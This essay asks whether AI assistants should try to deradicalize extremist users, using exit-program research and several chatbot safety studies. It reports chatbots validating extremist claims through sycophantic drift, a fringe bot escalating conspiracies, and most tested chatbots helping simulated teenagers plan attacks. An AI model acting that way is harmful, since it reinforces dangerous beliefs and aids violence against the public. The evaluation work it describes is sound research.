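# Should conversational AI try to deradicalize users? What the evidence from exit programs suggests

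## What deradicalizing a user would mean

Deradicalization means giving up an extremist ideology, or at least the part of it that justifies violence. Since the 1990s, governments and charities have run programs that help people leave violent movements, and some of these programs also try to deradicalize them. The work is slow, and people do it mostly face to face. But people with extremist views now also talk to AI assistants, and the companies that build the assistants have to decide how they should respond.

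Some of these conversations have come before violence. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged over 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion. *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, opens with his case. By October 2026, ICCT had counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, according to its *Tell me how to make a bomb*.

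Others want to use AI to counter extremism. ThroughLine is a startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired to steer users at risk of self-harm or domestic violence toward crisis support. It is now exploring a chatbot for people drawn to violent extremism, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy brief from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), mentions projects that would use a chatbot to "de-radicalize" people in rehabilitation programs. The OSCE calls the effectiveness of most uses of generative AI in this field "largely unproven". Whether an ordinary assistant should attempt anything similar depends on what the attempt would involve, and the existing vocabulary makes that hard to specify.

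### Four terms

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept an extremist ideology or the use of violence to advance it. Governments disagree about whether the term requires accepting violence. In *Notice, check, share* (2026), the British government's guidance for schools, health services and local authorities, radicalization means coming to see terrorist violence as legitimate. Other governments use the word for any shift toward more extreme beliefs, whether or not the person accepts violence, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *'Radicalization' and 'violent extremism'*.

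Violent extremism is the support or use of violence in the name of an ideology. No definition is universally accepted, and the national ones that UNODC collects differ on whether violence must be involved. Australia's covers the beliefs and actions of people who "support or use violence" for ideological, religious or political goals. Britain's 2015 strategy defined "extremism", without the word "violent", as vocal or active opposition to fundamental values such as democracy and the rule of law. A user who argues calmly for a monarchy without elections might count as an extremist under the British definition but would not under the Australian one. The narrower definition is better for an assistant that talks to the general public, because potentially millions of people hold views that somebody else would call radical, and very few of them ever act violently.

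Disengagement means that a person stops taking part in an extremist group or in violence, whatever they still believe, while deradicalization means that their beliefs change. The psychologist John Horgan made roughly this distinction at a Wilson Center event, and most of the field follows him, though scholars disagree about how much belief has to change. *Deradicalization in history and psychology*, by Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison, compares rival definitions. Horgan and Kurt Braddock require a lasting change of orientation that presumably lowers the risk of a return to terrorism. Mark Dechesne requires the radical thoughts to disappear. Angel Rabasa and colleagues go further and require the person to embrace mainstream values. A company that adopted Rabasa's definition would be steering its users toward the political mainstream, which is a far larger undertaking than talking someone out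 of violence. Here, deradicalization means giving up the ideology or its justification of violence, whether or not the person joins the mainstream.

A former American neo-Nazi whom researchers call "Sarah" shows that people can doubt an extremist ideology while becoming more involved in the movement behind it. Horgan, Altier and colleagues interviewed her at length, and *One woman's deradicalisation* (Jarrett, 2016) retells her story. She fell in with skinheads as an alienated teenager, more for the belonging than for the doctrine. Her doubts began early. She was dating a Hispanic man, which went against everything her group stood for, and the image of an infant killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing deepened her doubts. She stayed anyway, drank more and became more involved, because the group still gave her protection and a sense of worth. At that stage she had begun to deradicalize without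 disengaging at all.

After an armed robbery, she was arrested and imprisoned, which took her out of the group though she had not chosen to leave. She had disengaged, but much of her racism remained. It faded over the following years, as black women in the prison befriended her, she took a degree, and she taught other inmates to read. Even after her release she had to catch and challenge racist thoughts, which she compared to breaking a bad habit. Horgan and his colleagues call the account partial and idiosyncratic. One life cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show that leaving a group does not guarantee giving up its beliefs, or the reverse.

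A change in behavior can also lead to a change in belief, or the other way around. Suedfeld and colleagues point to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two things that contradict each other. Someone who believes in armed revolution, gives up violence for whatever reason and finds life better for it may revise the belief to fit. Most people imagine the opposite order, in which a person decides that violence is wrong and then stops. Conversation is suited to this order because an assistant can address a belief directly, but it cannot find anyone a flat in another town or keep them away from old friends. Experts disagree about which change to aim for. *A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming*, from CREST, a British research center on security threats, treats a change of attitude as one of several routes out of violence. In practice, exit programs aim more often at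 behavior than at belief.

### Prevention and exit programs

Practitioners classify their work by whom it is for. In *What can democracies do to prevent extremist violence?*, Haugstvedt and Bjørgo borrow this scheme from public health. Primary prevention is for a broad group, such as all schoolchildren. Secondary prevention is for people who show signs of risk, and tertiary prevention is for people already involved in extremism or convicted.

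Exit programs, which belong to the tertiary level, are organized services that help people leave extremist groups through counseling, practical help and often a mentor, a trained person who meets one participant regularly over months. The first ones began in Norway in the late 1990s. EXIT-Germany's *We Provide Ways Out Of Extremism* describes a program that a former police detective and a former neo-Nazi leader started in 2000. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, also runs a program, described in its *Exit programme for right-wing extremists*. It offers participants a personal exit plan, a critical look back at the ideology and, more mundanely, help finding support for debts or addiction.

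### What an assistant can do

An assistant can respond to an extremist view in at least seven ways, which run roughly from least to most intrusive.

1. Refuse. The assistant declines to discuss the subject or to help with the request.
2. Answer factually. It explains what a group believes or what the figures on migration are, and leaves the user's opinions alone.
3. Disagree when the view comes up. If the user states something false or defends violence, the assistant objects, gives its reasons and moves on.
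4. Argue to change the belief. Now persuasion is the purpose. One form is the debunking dialogue, in which an AI system answers a person's own reasons for a false belief with evidence.
5. Refer to human help. The assistant directs the user to a helpline, an exit program or another service, without passing on who they are.
6. Run a sustained intervention. Over many sessions it tries to do some of what a mentor does: build trust, return to earlier conversations, follow the person's progress.
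7. Report to an authority. The company passes information about an identified user to the police or a similar body.

Giving a phone number at the end of an answer ranks higher than an hour of argument because it suggests that the assistant thinks the user needs help, and some people will resent that more than being contradicted. The order is debatable, since a phone number takes up less of the user's time.

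A single argument is very different from a sustained intervention. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism), observes that most online efforts so far are single contacts, such as an ad that somebody clicks, and lack the long trust-building that psychological change seems to need. Chatbots might provide some of that continuity, but the practitioners in Blasiak's 2025 workshops unanimously agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them.

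Whether an assistant should try to deradicalize users therefore depends on what it would do. Hardly anyone objects to an assistant that corrects a false statistic, but more people would object to one that quietly works on a user's politics for three months or calls the police. Developers can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because the assistant will give the user some reply, even if only a refusal. OpenAI (2025) already includes an instruction on users vulnerable to radicalization in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

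### Four users

Four imagined users show how much depends on who is typing.

User A is a student who asks what a terrorist group believes and why people join it. These questions don't call for prevention of any kind. Under the British guidance, *Notice, check, share*, an academic interest in war or weapons is generally not a reason for referral. The AI can either give A a good factual answer or refuse needlessly.

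User B is 17 and lonely, and repeats the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory that migrants are replacing the native population, but does not mention violence. "Us vs them" language is on the British list of possible warning signs, but under the same guidance such behavior can have many other causes and does not by itself justify a referral. B might be a candidate for secondary prevention, or might be a teenager trying out something from a video. The AI could respond with factual answers, disagreement, persuasion or referral, and B's age makes the later options in that list more delicate.

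User C belongs to a violent group, has doubts and is afraid to leave. C resembles Sarah before her arrest. A CREST review of research published since 2017 found that disagreeing with a group's ideology or tactics is not enough to make someone leave, because the person must also see a chance to get out safely and for good. Fear for their physical safety holds people back and can later drive them to return. More argument about the ideology may add little to what C has already thought. C lacks a way out, and exit programs exist for people in this situation.

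User D calls violence justified and names a target. Whether somebody is about to get hurt now matters more than what the user believes. The British guidance is to call the emergency number if there is immediate danger to life. Companies have found it harder to decide whether to contact the police. After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that the attacker had allegedly planned it with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had not contacted local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, give the case as a reason for building a new safety test for chatbots.

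### The case for trying

The argument that an assistant should try to deradicalize users is seldom set out in full. Its strongest version needs six premises.

1. Assistants meet such users and can respond competently. Competence includes noticing what kind of conversation this is. It also includes resisting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the cost of accuracy.
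2. Exit work helps people leave. If trained mentors who know their participants for months make no difference, software has little to imitate.
3. Text can carry what helps, even when an AI system writes it. This fails if the help lies mainly in housing, protection or the company of another human being.
4. The attempt does not do more harm than good. The main worry is backfire, meaning an attempt to weaken a belief or involvement that strengthens it or causes another harm.
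5. Developers can identify the right users. Every method of doing so will produce some false positives, users flagged as at risk who are not.
6. A company's assistant is entitled to try. Even an effective attempt might be paternalism, that is, interfering with a person's choices or beliefs, without their consent, for their own good.

The assistant should try if all six conditions hold. Not every response requires all six, though, and much of the disagreement about "AI deradicalization" comes from people defending one response while their opponents attack another.

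| Response | Premises it depends on | Users for whom it is a live question |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None of the six | A, D |
| Answer factually | Competence | A, B |
| Disagree when the view comes up | Competence; no net harm | B, D |
| Argue to change the belief | Competence; help through text; no net harm; identification; entitlement | B, D |
| Refer to human help | Competence; exit work helps; no net harm; identification, loosely | B, C, D |
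| Run a sustained intervention | All six | B, C |
| Report to an authority | No net harm; identification, strictly; entitlement | D |

When an assistant disagrees with B and says the replacement claim is false, its answer is accurate even if B still believes the claim. If the goal is to change B's mind, it also matters whether AI dialogue changes minds and whether anyone gave the company that job.

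Referral depends on exit work being effective, but not on what an AI system can achieve by text, because a human does the work afterwards. It can also tolerate less certain identification, since an unwanted phone number is easier to ignore than an unwanted program of persuasion. An assistant that took on a mentor's role with C would need every premise on the list, including the claim that a company may form that sort of relationship with a user. Reporting D to the police depends on whether the company has read the threat correctly, whether the report prevents more harm than it causes, and whether the company has the standing to make it. It doesn't require a theory of how people leave extremist groups. It does require the most reliable identification of the three, because a false positive can bring officers to the door of someone who was only angry or writing a novel.

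## What assistants are told to do and how they respond to extremist users

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) prohibits models from contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. Models must not praise, endorse or aid such agendas, though they may discuss them factually or critically. Under the same rule, if a user "shows signs of vulnerability to radicalization", the model should try to de-escalate and discourage involvement. Where relevant, it should add that the ideology is harmful and widely discredited. It should do all of this without moralizing or lecturing.

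The rule has "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. Of the seven responses an assistant can give, it comes closest to disagreeing when the view comes up. It is mainly about behavior, since the model should discourage *involvement*, and OpenAI doesn't ask the model to keep arguing until the user changes their mind. A separate rule against political persuasion tailored to one person would also make such arguing awkward.

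### The answer to a would-be recruit

OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample exchanges. When a user asks about ISIS, the approved answer describes the organization in a few factual sentences, which is all User A, the student, needs. When a user asks for a pamphlet to draw young people into ISIS, the model refuses, offers to explain how such pamphlets work, and mentions programs that help at-risk young people find belonging and purpose.

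In a third example, the user has been considering joining ISIS and adds, "They say they defend traditions." In the approved answer, the assistant explains that many governments list ISIS as a terrorist organization and that the group is responsible for violence and human rights abuses. It warns that supporting such a group is illegal in many places and can have serious consequences. It also suggests talking to someone the user trusts, or to mental health or crisis services.

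All of this is accurate, but the answer doesn't address the one thing the user has revealed about themselves, that they care about traditions and have heard that ISIS defends them. A friend would probably ask about that first. Oddly, the answer to the person who is thinking of joining leaves out the programs for young people at risk, which appear in the answer to the person who wanted a recruitment pamphlet.

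The same answer would help User C, the doubting member of a violent group, even less. C already knows what the group does, and a legal warning might give C a reason to keep quiet, since C may already have broken the law. The people C trusts may be other members, and the person answering a general crisis line may not know how to get someone safely out of an armed group. OpenAI wrote the example for someone joining a group, so judging it by C's needs is a little unfair. But the rule has no example for someone leaving, and one sentence naming an exit program would help C more than the rest of the answer.

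OpenAI's closest example to User D, who names a target, is a user who writes only "I want to shoot someone." The approved reply suggests talking to someone the user trusts or seeking professional support, and offers further help. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a minor fault because it prefers a reply that responds to the situation. That preference is sensible, but the approved reply is very mild for a user who has named a target.

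By contrast, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Both the constitution and Anthropic's usage policy, which governs what customers may do with the models, apply to extremist users through general principles. These principles allow Claude to adapt its reply to C's situation, which a scripted answer wouldn't, but they also make it harder for an outsider to predict what Claude will write.

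### How ten chatbots responded

OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow its document, so testers have to talk to the assistants to find out how they behave. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism, did this at some length with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) compared ten chatbots. Six were general assistants: ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta AI. Three were companions, which play the part of a friend or partner: Character.ai, Replika and Nomi. The tenth was Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network with a far-right following.

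Two analysts separately talked to each chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, they played a user in three phases of radicalization. The user is curious or aggrieved but holds no extremist views yet in the first phase, holds such views firmly in the second, and wants to act on them in the third. Every conversation opened with two fixed prompts and then followed a loose script, for up to ten prompts in all. That produced 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. Both analysts coded each reply by type and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

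About half of all replies were "active interventions", in which the chatbot rejected the harmful claim or set a limit. Excluding Arya, the share was about 55 percent. Another 20 percent of the mainstream replies were "uncritical validation", in which the chatbot accepted the user's framing without challenge. Outright encouragement made up 2 percent or less of mainstream replies in each subject. One in 30 mainstream replies scored 4 or 5, the range labeled higher-risk.

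| System | Kind | Average risk (1–5) | Higher-risk replies out of 180 | Most common type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 | Intervention with guidance or resources (75%) |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 | Intervention with guidance or resources (76%) |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 | Intervention with guidance or resources (72%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 | Intervention with guidance or resources (62%) |
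| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | Intervention without them (45%) |
| Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 | Deflection (22%) |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 | Intervention with guidance or resources (51%) |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | Uncritical validation (42%) |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | Uncritical validation (49%) |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 | Encouragement or escalation (76%) |

The product mattered much more than the subject or the phase. Nomi and Gemini together produced 36 of the 54 higher-risk replies from mainstream systems, while ChatGPT and Claude produced none. Zero out of 180 is a good result, but the sample is small. If the replies were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 60, but replies within one conversation are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater than that.

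Unlike the other chatbots, Arya gave higher-risk replies nine times in ten and often introduced conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. It still argued against violence and recommended legal means. When mainstream chatbots failed, they also tended to concede the ideology while objecting to violence, though a handful of replies to users who wanted to act were vague or permissive about violence. A few chatbots referred the misogynist user to online communities and influencers that share his views.

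Replies that rejected the user's claims had an average risk score of 1.2 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for refusing to continue and 1.9 for deflecting. The scoring guide gives the lowest score to replies that explicitly reject the harmful premise, which refusals rarely do. The ranking therefore partly reflects the researchers' definition of risk. That definition may be a good one, but the ranking doesn't show how refusal affects users.

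The best-scoring type of reply, intervention with guidance or resources, was also by far the longest, at 441 words on average. A lonely 17-year-old like User B may not read that much, and may take it for the kind of lecture OpenAI wants its models to avoid. The category includes structured advice as well as pointers to support services, so an assistant could score very well without ever mentioning a person who could help, and the category can't be used to measure how often assistants make referrals.

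### Longer conversations and later phases

The average risk score among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. On the ISD scale, 1.6 falls between no risk and low risk, and 2.1 is slightly above low risk. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, which together account for about half of the average rise. Claude's score did not change measurably, while Grok's rose by 0.1 and ChatGPT's by 0.3. In some conversations, Nomi flatly rejected an extremist claim early on but had adopted it by the tenth reply.

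The analysts may have caused some of this rise. They had instructions to press harder with their own prompts wherever a chatbot validated the user or reasoned inconsistently, so the weaker systems probably faced tougher questioning. A determined user might do the same. The rise is best read as a measure of how well each chatbot withstands pressure, and an ordinary user might apply less.

The companions did worse than the general assistants, with an average risk of 2.0 against 1.5. Part of the gap may come from the setup again, because the researchers gave the companions a personality whose traits included being "judgement-free", edgy and loyal, and such a personality is unlikely to object much. The result is still relevant because people do choose such personalities, but it doesn't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the personality. The companion label is also an imperfect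 guide to risk, since Character.ai, a companion, had a lower average risk than Gemini or Meta AI.

Assistants in these conversations did not become firmer as users came closer to acting. Interventions of both kinds made up 53 percent of mainstream replies in the first phase and 56 percent in the last. The share that came with guidance or resources fell from 45 to 36 percent, so users who were considering action, and most needed somewhere to turn, were less likely to get detailed help.

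Uncritical validation was most common in the first phase, where it made up a quarter of replies. Users like B, or people slightly less committed, fall into this phase, and a plain correction may be easiest to give there. The chatbots intervened in 61 percent of replies about antisemitism but 49 percent of replies about misogyny, where they more often set out several perspectives without rejecting the claim. The study did not cover jihadist ideology, so it can't show how well ChatGPT follows the rule that OpenAI illustrates with ISIS.

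Dukić and colleagues single out Claude as the only system that consistently de-escalated. The scores alone hardly justify that, since Grok was only 0.2 points behind. Claude differed more in how often it recognized where a series of messages was heading. In one published exchange, it pointed out the pattern, suggested constructive things to do and encouraged the user to have a difficult conversation with someone they trusted. The researchers infer that such systems, working with practitioners, could support both secondary and tertiary prevention. The inference has some support for secondary prevention, because a user like B would get a relevant and fairly tactful objection, but tertiary prevention requires a good deal more than that.

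OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so the rankings may have changed.

### How rapport turns into agreement

Sycophancy probably explains part of what went wrong with Nomi. Developers train assistants partly on signs that users like the replies, and people tend to like being agreed with, so the training also rewards agreement, even if nobody intended it. Makers of AI companions have a second incentive to encourage agreement, because they want the relationship to continue.

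Suppose B writes about having no friends at school, and the assistant replies with sympathy, which is kind and harmless. B then writes that there is nobody left in town to be friends with because migrants have replaced everyone. A reply such as "that makes sense, it must be painful to watch" may be meant to acknowledge B's loneliness, but it also accepts the theory about migrants, and B's next message builds on that acceptance. The assistant generates each reply from the whole conversation, which now includes its own agreement, and an objection at that point would break with the tone of its earlier replies.

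Dukić and colleagues consider two explanations for the decline over a conversation. An assistant's early objections may have less influence as the text grows, or the assistant may be adapting to what the user seems to want. Their study can't separate the two, and both could be true.

An assistant can sympathize with users without agreeing with them, though, so developers don't have to make it colder to make it less sycophantic. In its guidance on delusions, OpenAI tells its models to affirm what a user feels without affirming an ungrounded belief. The ISD data suggest that this is feasible. ChatGPT-5.1 offered emotional validation in 43 percent of its replies, one of the highest shares in the study, and produced no higher-risk replies. Nomi offered it in only 16 percent and produced more higher-risk replies than any other mainstream system. Across all the chatbots, emotional validation accompanied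 rebuttals more often than uncritical validation.

Sycophancy also varies between versions of the same product. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after concerns that its agreeableness reinforced harmful beliefs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used another AI model, Kimi K2, to play a user in difficult personal conversations with ChatGPT. Two research assistants and an AI judge graded the 56 conversations, which ran 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced fewer delusions.

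The conversations were not about extremism, but the study points to a problem for anyone who tests for it. The same models behaved quite differently through the API, which developers use to connect software to a model. Automated tests almost always use the API, while ordinary users almost never do. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* concludes that API tests are not enough to assess what happens in real conversations.

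Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, is the best-known case of a real user in this position. According to Dukić and colleagues, his Replika companion never explicitly advocated terrorism, but it kept affirming him as his fantasy became a mission. He was using the 2021 version of Replika, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. Still, the researchers saw a similar pattern in their weaker systems, where agreement was much more common than incitement.

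### Users who ask for help with violence

Some users want help with an attack more than they want a discussion. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested how ten popular chatbots respond to such users. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. About three quarters of the replies gave some assistance, and only 12 percent discouraged the supposed attacker. At an event of the European Union's online safety platform, CCDH mentioned one chatbot that signed off by wishing the user a "happy and safe shooting" (notes from Better Internet for Kids, 2026).

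Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the user. Gizmodo describes My AI as little more than a wrapper around ChatGPT, which was among the eight assistants that helped. If that description is right, the company that deploys a model can make it considerably safer or less safe than the company that trained it did.

The test was fairly small, with 720 replies and only two tries per combination. The products have also changed since then. Google and OpenAI responded by pointing to newer models with better safety features, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Later tests suggest that large differences between chatbots remain. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get harmful content from four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026, and about one attempt in three succeeded. Their audit covered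 the harms in Canada's online safety law, so it was much broader than extremism. On one request given to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation and ChatGPT fell somewhere in between. In October 2026, three in five models failed a terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported.

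ChatGPT failed CCDH's test and then did very well in ISD's. The tests may have used different versions, but they also involved different tasks. ISD's analysts mostly wanted the chatbot to agree with something, while CCDH's testers wanted practical information. An assistant can reject an antisemitic theory at length and still answer a factual question because it failed to connect the question's purpose with earlier messages. Responding well to User B is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will respond well to User D.

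CCDH and ISD also want somewhat different things from an assistant. Imran Ahmed, who heads CCDH, wrote that such requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal" (quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals). ISD's researchers think that ending the conversation can waste a chance to dissuade somebody. An assistant could satisfy both by refusing to help but continuing to talk to the person. This is consistent with CCDH's own distinction between refusing and discouraging, and with OpenAI's preference for a reply over a bare refusal.

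Other users ask an assistant to do the persuading for them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, built an evaluation that measures whether a model will try to persuade someone of a harmful position, whether or not it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading models of the time complied with such requests, including some to glorify terrorism. This would be a serious weakness in an assistant that is supposed to talk users out of extremism, because a user who dislikes its objections could open a new conversation, ask for the best case for the group, and get it from the same product.

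### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation worked with Digital Public Square to build Elevate, a benchmark that tests eleven chatbots specifically on conversations that could lead toward violence. The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Mackenzie Rice, who works on Elevate at the foundation, explains the benchmark's design in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

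Elevate separates two kinds of conversation that ISD's first phase combines. In "exploration" scenarios, the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognize when the risk justifies refusing or leaving something out. In "expression" scenarios, the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically. The first kind tests how an assistant treats users who resemble A on the surface, and the second tests how it treats users like B. An assistant could easily pass one test and fail the other. A very cautious assistant would handle risky questions well but might also refuse A.

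The developers drew up the criteria in workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. At a minimum, a chatbot must neither endorse ideological escalation nor introduce it unprompted. Windeler and Rice explain that the developers based the prompts for the scenarios on openly available material about real extremists. A panel, some of whose members work directly with people leaving violent extremism, then checked whether the prompts were realistic. That is an advantage over a test in which AI researchers imagine what an extremist would type.

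A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice attributes this rule to the judges' disagreement about where harm begins. Majority voting gives a usable result, but it treats a narrow failure the same as a unanimous one. This hardly matters for a user who is planning an attack, because the judges will mostly agree. But for B, who may only be venting, the verdict could depend on who is on the panel.

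### Simulated users

None of the users in these tests was at risk of joining an extremist group. ISD's were analysts following a script, CCDH's were researchers posing as boys, and Elevate's were simulated. The scores therefore measure what a chatbot writes, but not how it affects the person reading it. A real user might reconsider after a reply with a perfect score, or might switch to Arya. A clumsy reply might do no harm to someone who was never serious.

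FAR.AI's researchers say they measure only attempts to persuade, partly because experiments with people are expensive and ethically difficult when the topic is harmful, and simulated people are too unrealistic to show how beliefs change. ISD's researchers also note that little data connects conversations about extremism with what people later do.

The tests are also much shorter than the relationships that cause the most concern. ISD stopped at ten exchanges, while Chail's case involved thousands of messages. Risk in the weaker systems was still rising at that point, and it might have kept rising or leveled off in longer conversations.

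The ISD study's results give some reason to trust the better assistants with User B's conspiracy theory, but the study includes no conversation like User C's, in which a frightened member of a violent group asks an assistant how to leave. Its three phases follow a person from curiosity to conviction to action, and the person doesn't want to get out in any of them.

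## How exit programs and their mentors work

*When good intentions are not enough* (Christensen, 2015) notes that extremist groups have high turnover and that most members leave at some point. Exit programs therefore try to help along a process that often happens anyway, and their methods are easier to understand if we know why people leave.

### Why people leave

Researchers divide the reasons people leave into push factors, which make life in the group harder to bear, and pull factors, which make life outside more attractive. *Turning away from terrorism*, by Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, collects both kinds from earlier studies. The push factors are mostly disappointments. A recruit who hoped to build bombs may spend the days as a lookout, the leaders may turn out to be useless, the strategy may not be working, or years of secrecy and stress may burn the person out. Loss of faith in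 the ideology is only one of the seven push factors. The pull factors include a job, a partner, children, friends with moderate views and an amnesty.

Felix Benneckenstein, a songwriter on the German far right, ignored his doubts for years. CBS News reported that they surfaced after fellow neo-Nazis attacked a friend of his and he went to jail. In *'For a neo-nazi drop-out everything collapses'* (Grunau, 2015), an exit counselor says more generally that the best help is "repression or love".

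Push factors seem to matter more than pull factors. Altier, Horgan and two colleagues later analyzed 87 autobiographical accounts of leaving a terrorist group (summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*). The most prominent reasons were disillusionment with the group's strategy, leaders, members or daily routine, and to some extent burnout. These drove more decisions to leave than a change of belief did.

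Ideas still play some part. *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism*, a study based on interviews with 15 former extremists, identifies a shift in thinking about ideology and morality as one of four push factors for leaving. But such a shift can happen without an argument. The interviewees also described humanizing experiences with members of other groups, like those "Sarah" had in prison.

All this evidence comes from people's recollections. Altier and colleagues warn that former members may use their accounts to justify themselves, that those who talk may differ from those who don't, and that studies lack a comparison group of people who stayed. Former members may also find it easier to call their leaders hypocrites than to admit they lost an argument. The accounts could therefore understate the role of argument in why people leave, though probably not by enough to make it the main reason.

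Christensen, a Danish researcher who spent two months at Exit Sweden in 2012, went further, telling ScienceNordic that people never sit at home and become convinced of an ideology. She said they come for the parties, the cheap beer and the friends, and develop the beliefs later. That may describe Swedish neo-Nazis of the time, but User B may have picked up a conspiracy theory from a video and has no group to leave. Argument might matter more for someone like B, but research on former group members can't settle whether it does.

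A list of factors also doesn't explain why the same disappointment makes one person leave and another stay. Altier and colleagues borrow a model from the psychologist Caryl Rusbult, who first tested it on personal relationships:

*commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments*

Satisfaction is how the group's benefits, minus its drawbacks, compare with what the person expected. Alternatives are the quality of the life they could have elsewhere. Investments are what they have put into the group and would lose by leaving, such as friendships and years of effort, and Altier and colleagues also count threats against people who leave. The model has done well in 52 studies with 11,582 participants, but these were mostly about couples, jobs and other ordinary commitments.

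In these terms, User C has little satisfaction left, but may have poor alternatives and good reason to expect revenge. In *How to use campaigns for exit work?*, Wichmann (2022) counted more than 39 far-right songs about people who leave, including one called "Death for Traitors". Arguing more against the ideology would only lower C's satisfaction further. A new home would improve C's alternatives, and protection would make leaving less dangerous.

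Leaving also takes time. The sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had given up roles as different as priest, spouse and convict. She described a sequence in which people begin to doubt their role, look for alternatives, reach a turning point and then build a new identity. Some people doubt for years, and some never get past that stage. Altier and colleagues have strong reservations about the fixed order of the stages, but the sequence suggests that C's doubts could last a long time without leading C to leave.

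### The need to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues offer a more general explanation. People need to feel that they matter, and extremism can meet that need. A humiliation, a failure or a chance of glory makes somebody look for a way to matter. Through an ideology, they come to believe that fighting for the cause will achieve this, and a group rewards them with respect when they fight. If this is right, someone who loses the ideology without replacing it still has the need, and may go back or join something similar.

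Exit Sweden's staff have seen people leave the white power movement and sometimes turn to another extremist movement, according to Ramboll's *Utvärdering av Exit* (2020), an evaluation for the Swedish government's center against violent extremism. One former client thought they might have joined a second group just for the fellowship if they had not had Exit to talk to.

A case in Christensen's study shows what can go wrong when a mentor attacks a client's sense of importance. A 14-year-old boy kept boasting that he could become a leader like Hitler. His coach, a former neo-Nazi whom Christensen calls Jeff, got sick of it and answered harshly. The boy got scared and broke off contact, and he was still in the movement when Jeff told the story. Jeff was surely right about the boy's prospects, but he couldn't yet offer him anything else that would make him feel as important.

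The theory has influenced practice. The European Commission's *Aarhus model* (2024) lists a text by Kruglanski and the Danish psychologist Preben Bertelsen among the city's materials. Kruglanski and colleagues also studied Sri Lanka's rehabilitation of detained Tamil Tigers, which used vocational training and other methods to give former fighters a respectable role. The theory's main weakness is that almost any motive, from revenge to a wish for friends, can count as a search for significance, which makes it hard to refute. It works better as advice to find out what the group gave a particular person and help them get it elsewhere.

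### Six programs

The first Norwegian project, which the researcher Tore Bjørgo set up in 1997, inspired both EXIT-Germany and Exit Sweden, as he recalls on the website of the research network VORTEX. Both programs are voluntary. Charities run them, which is unusual, since governments led or backed every program in the 15 studies that *Reintegration* (Zeuthen, 2021) reviewed in depth.

Independence from the authorities matters to people who may have committed crimes. EXIT-Germany gives the authorities no information without explicit permission, according to Wichmann. It waits for people to get in touch, which serves as a first test of their motivation. It can help clients move or change identity, but its *Aims* rules out giving them money or protecting them from prosecution. Clients are typically between 18 and 35, mostly men, and have spent five to ten years in the far right, some as leaders.

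Exit Sweden is part of Fryshuset, a large youth center in Stockholm. Most clients contact it themselves, and most have already left their group when they do, so much of its work concerns life after leaving. C would be at an unusually early stage for a client.

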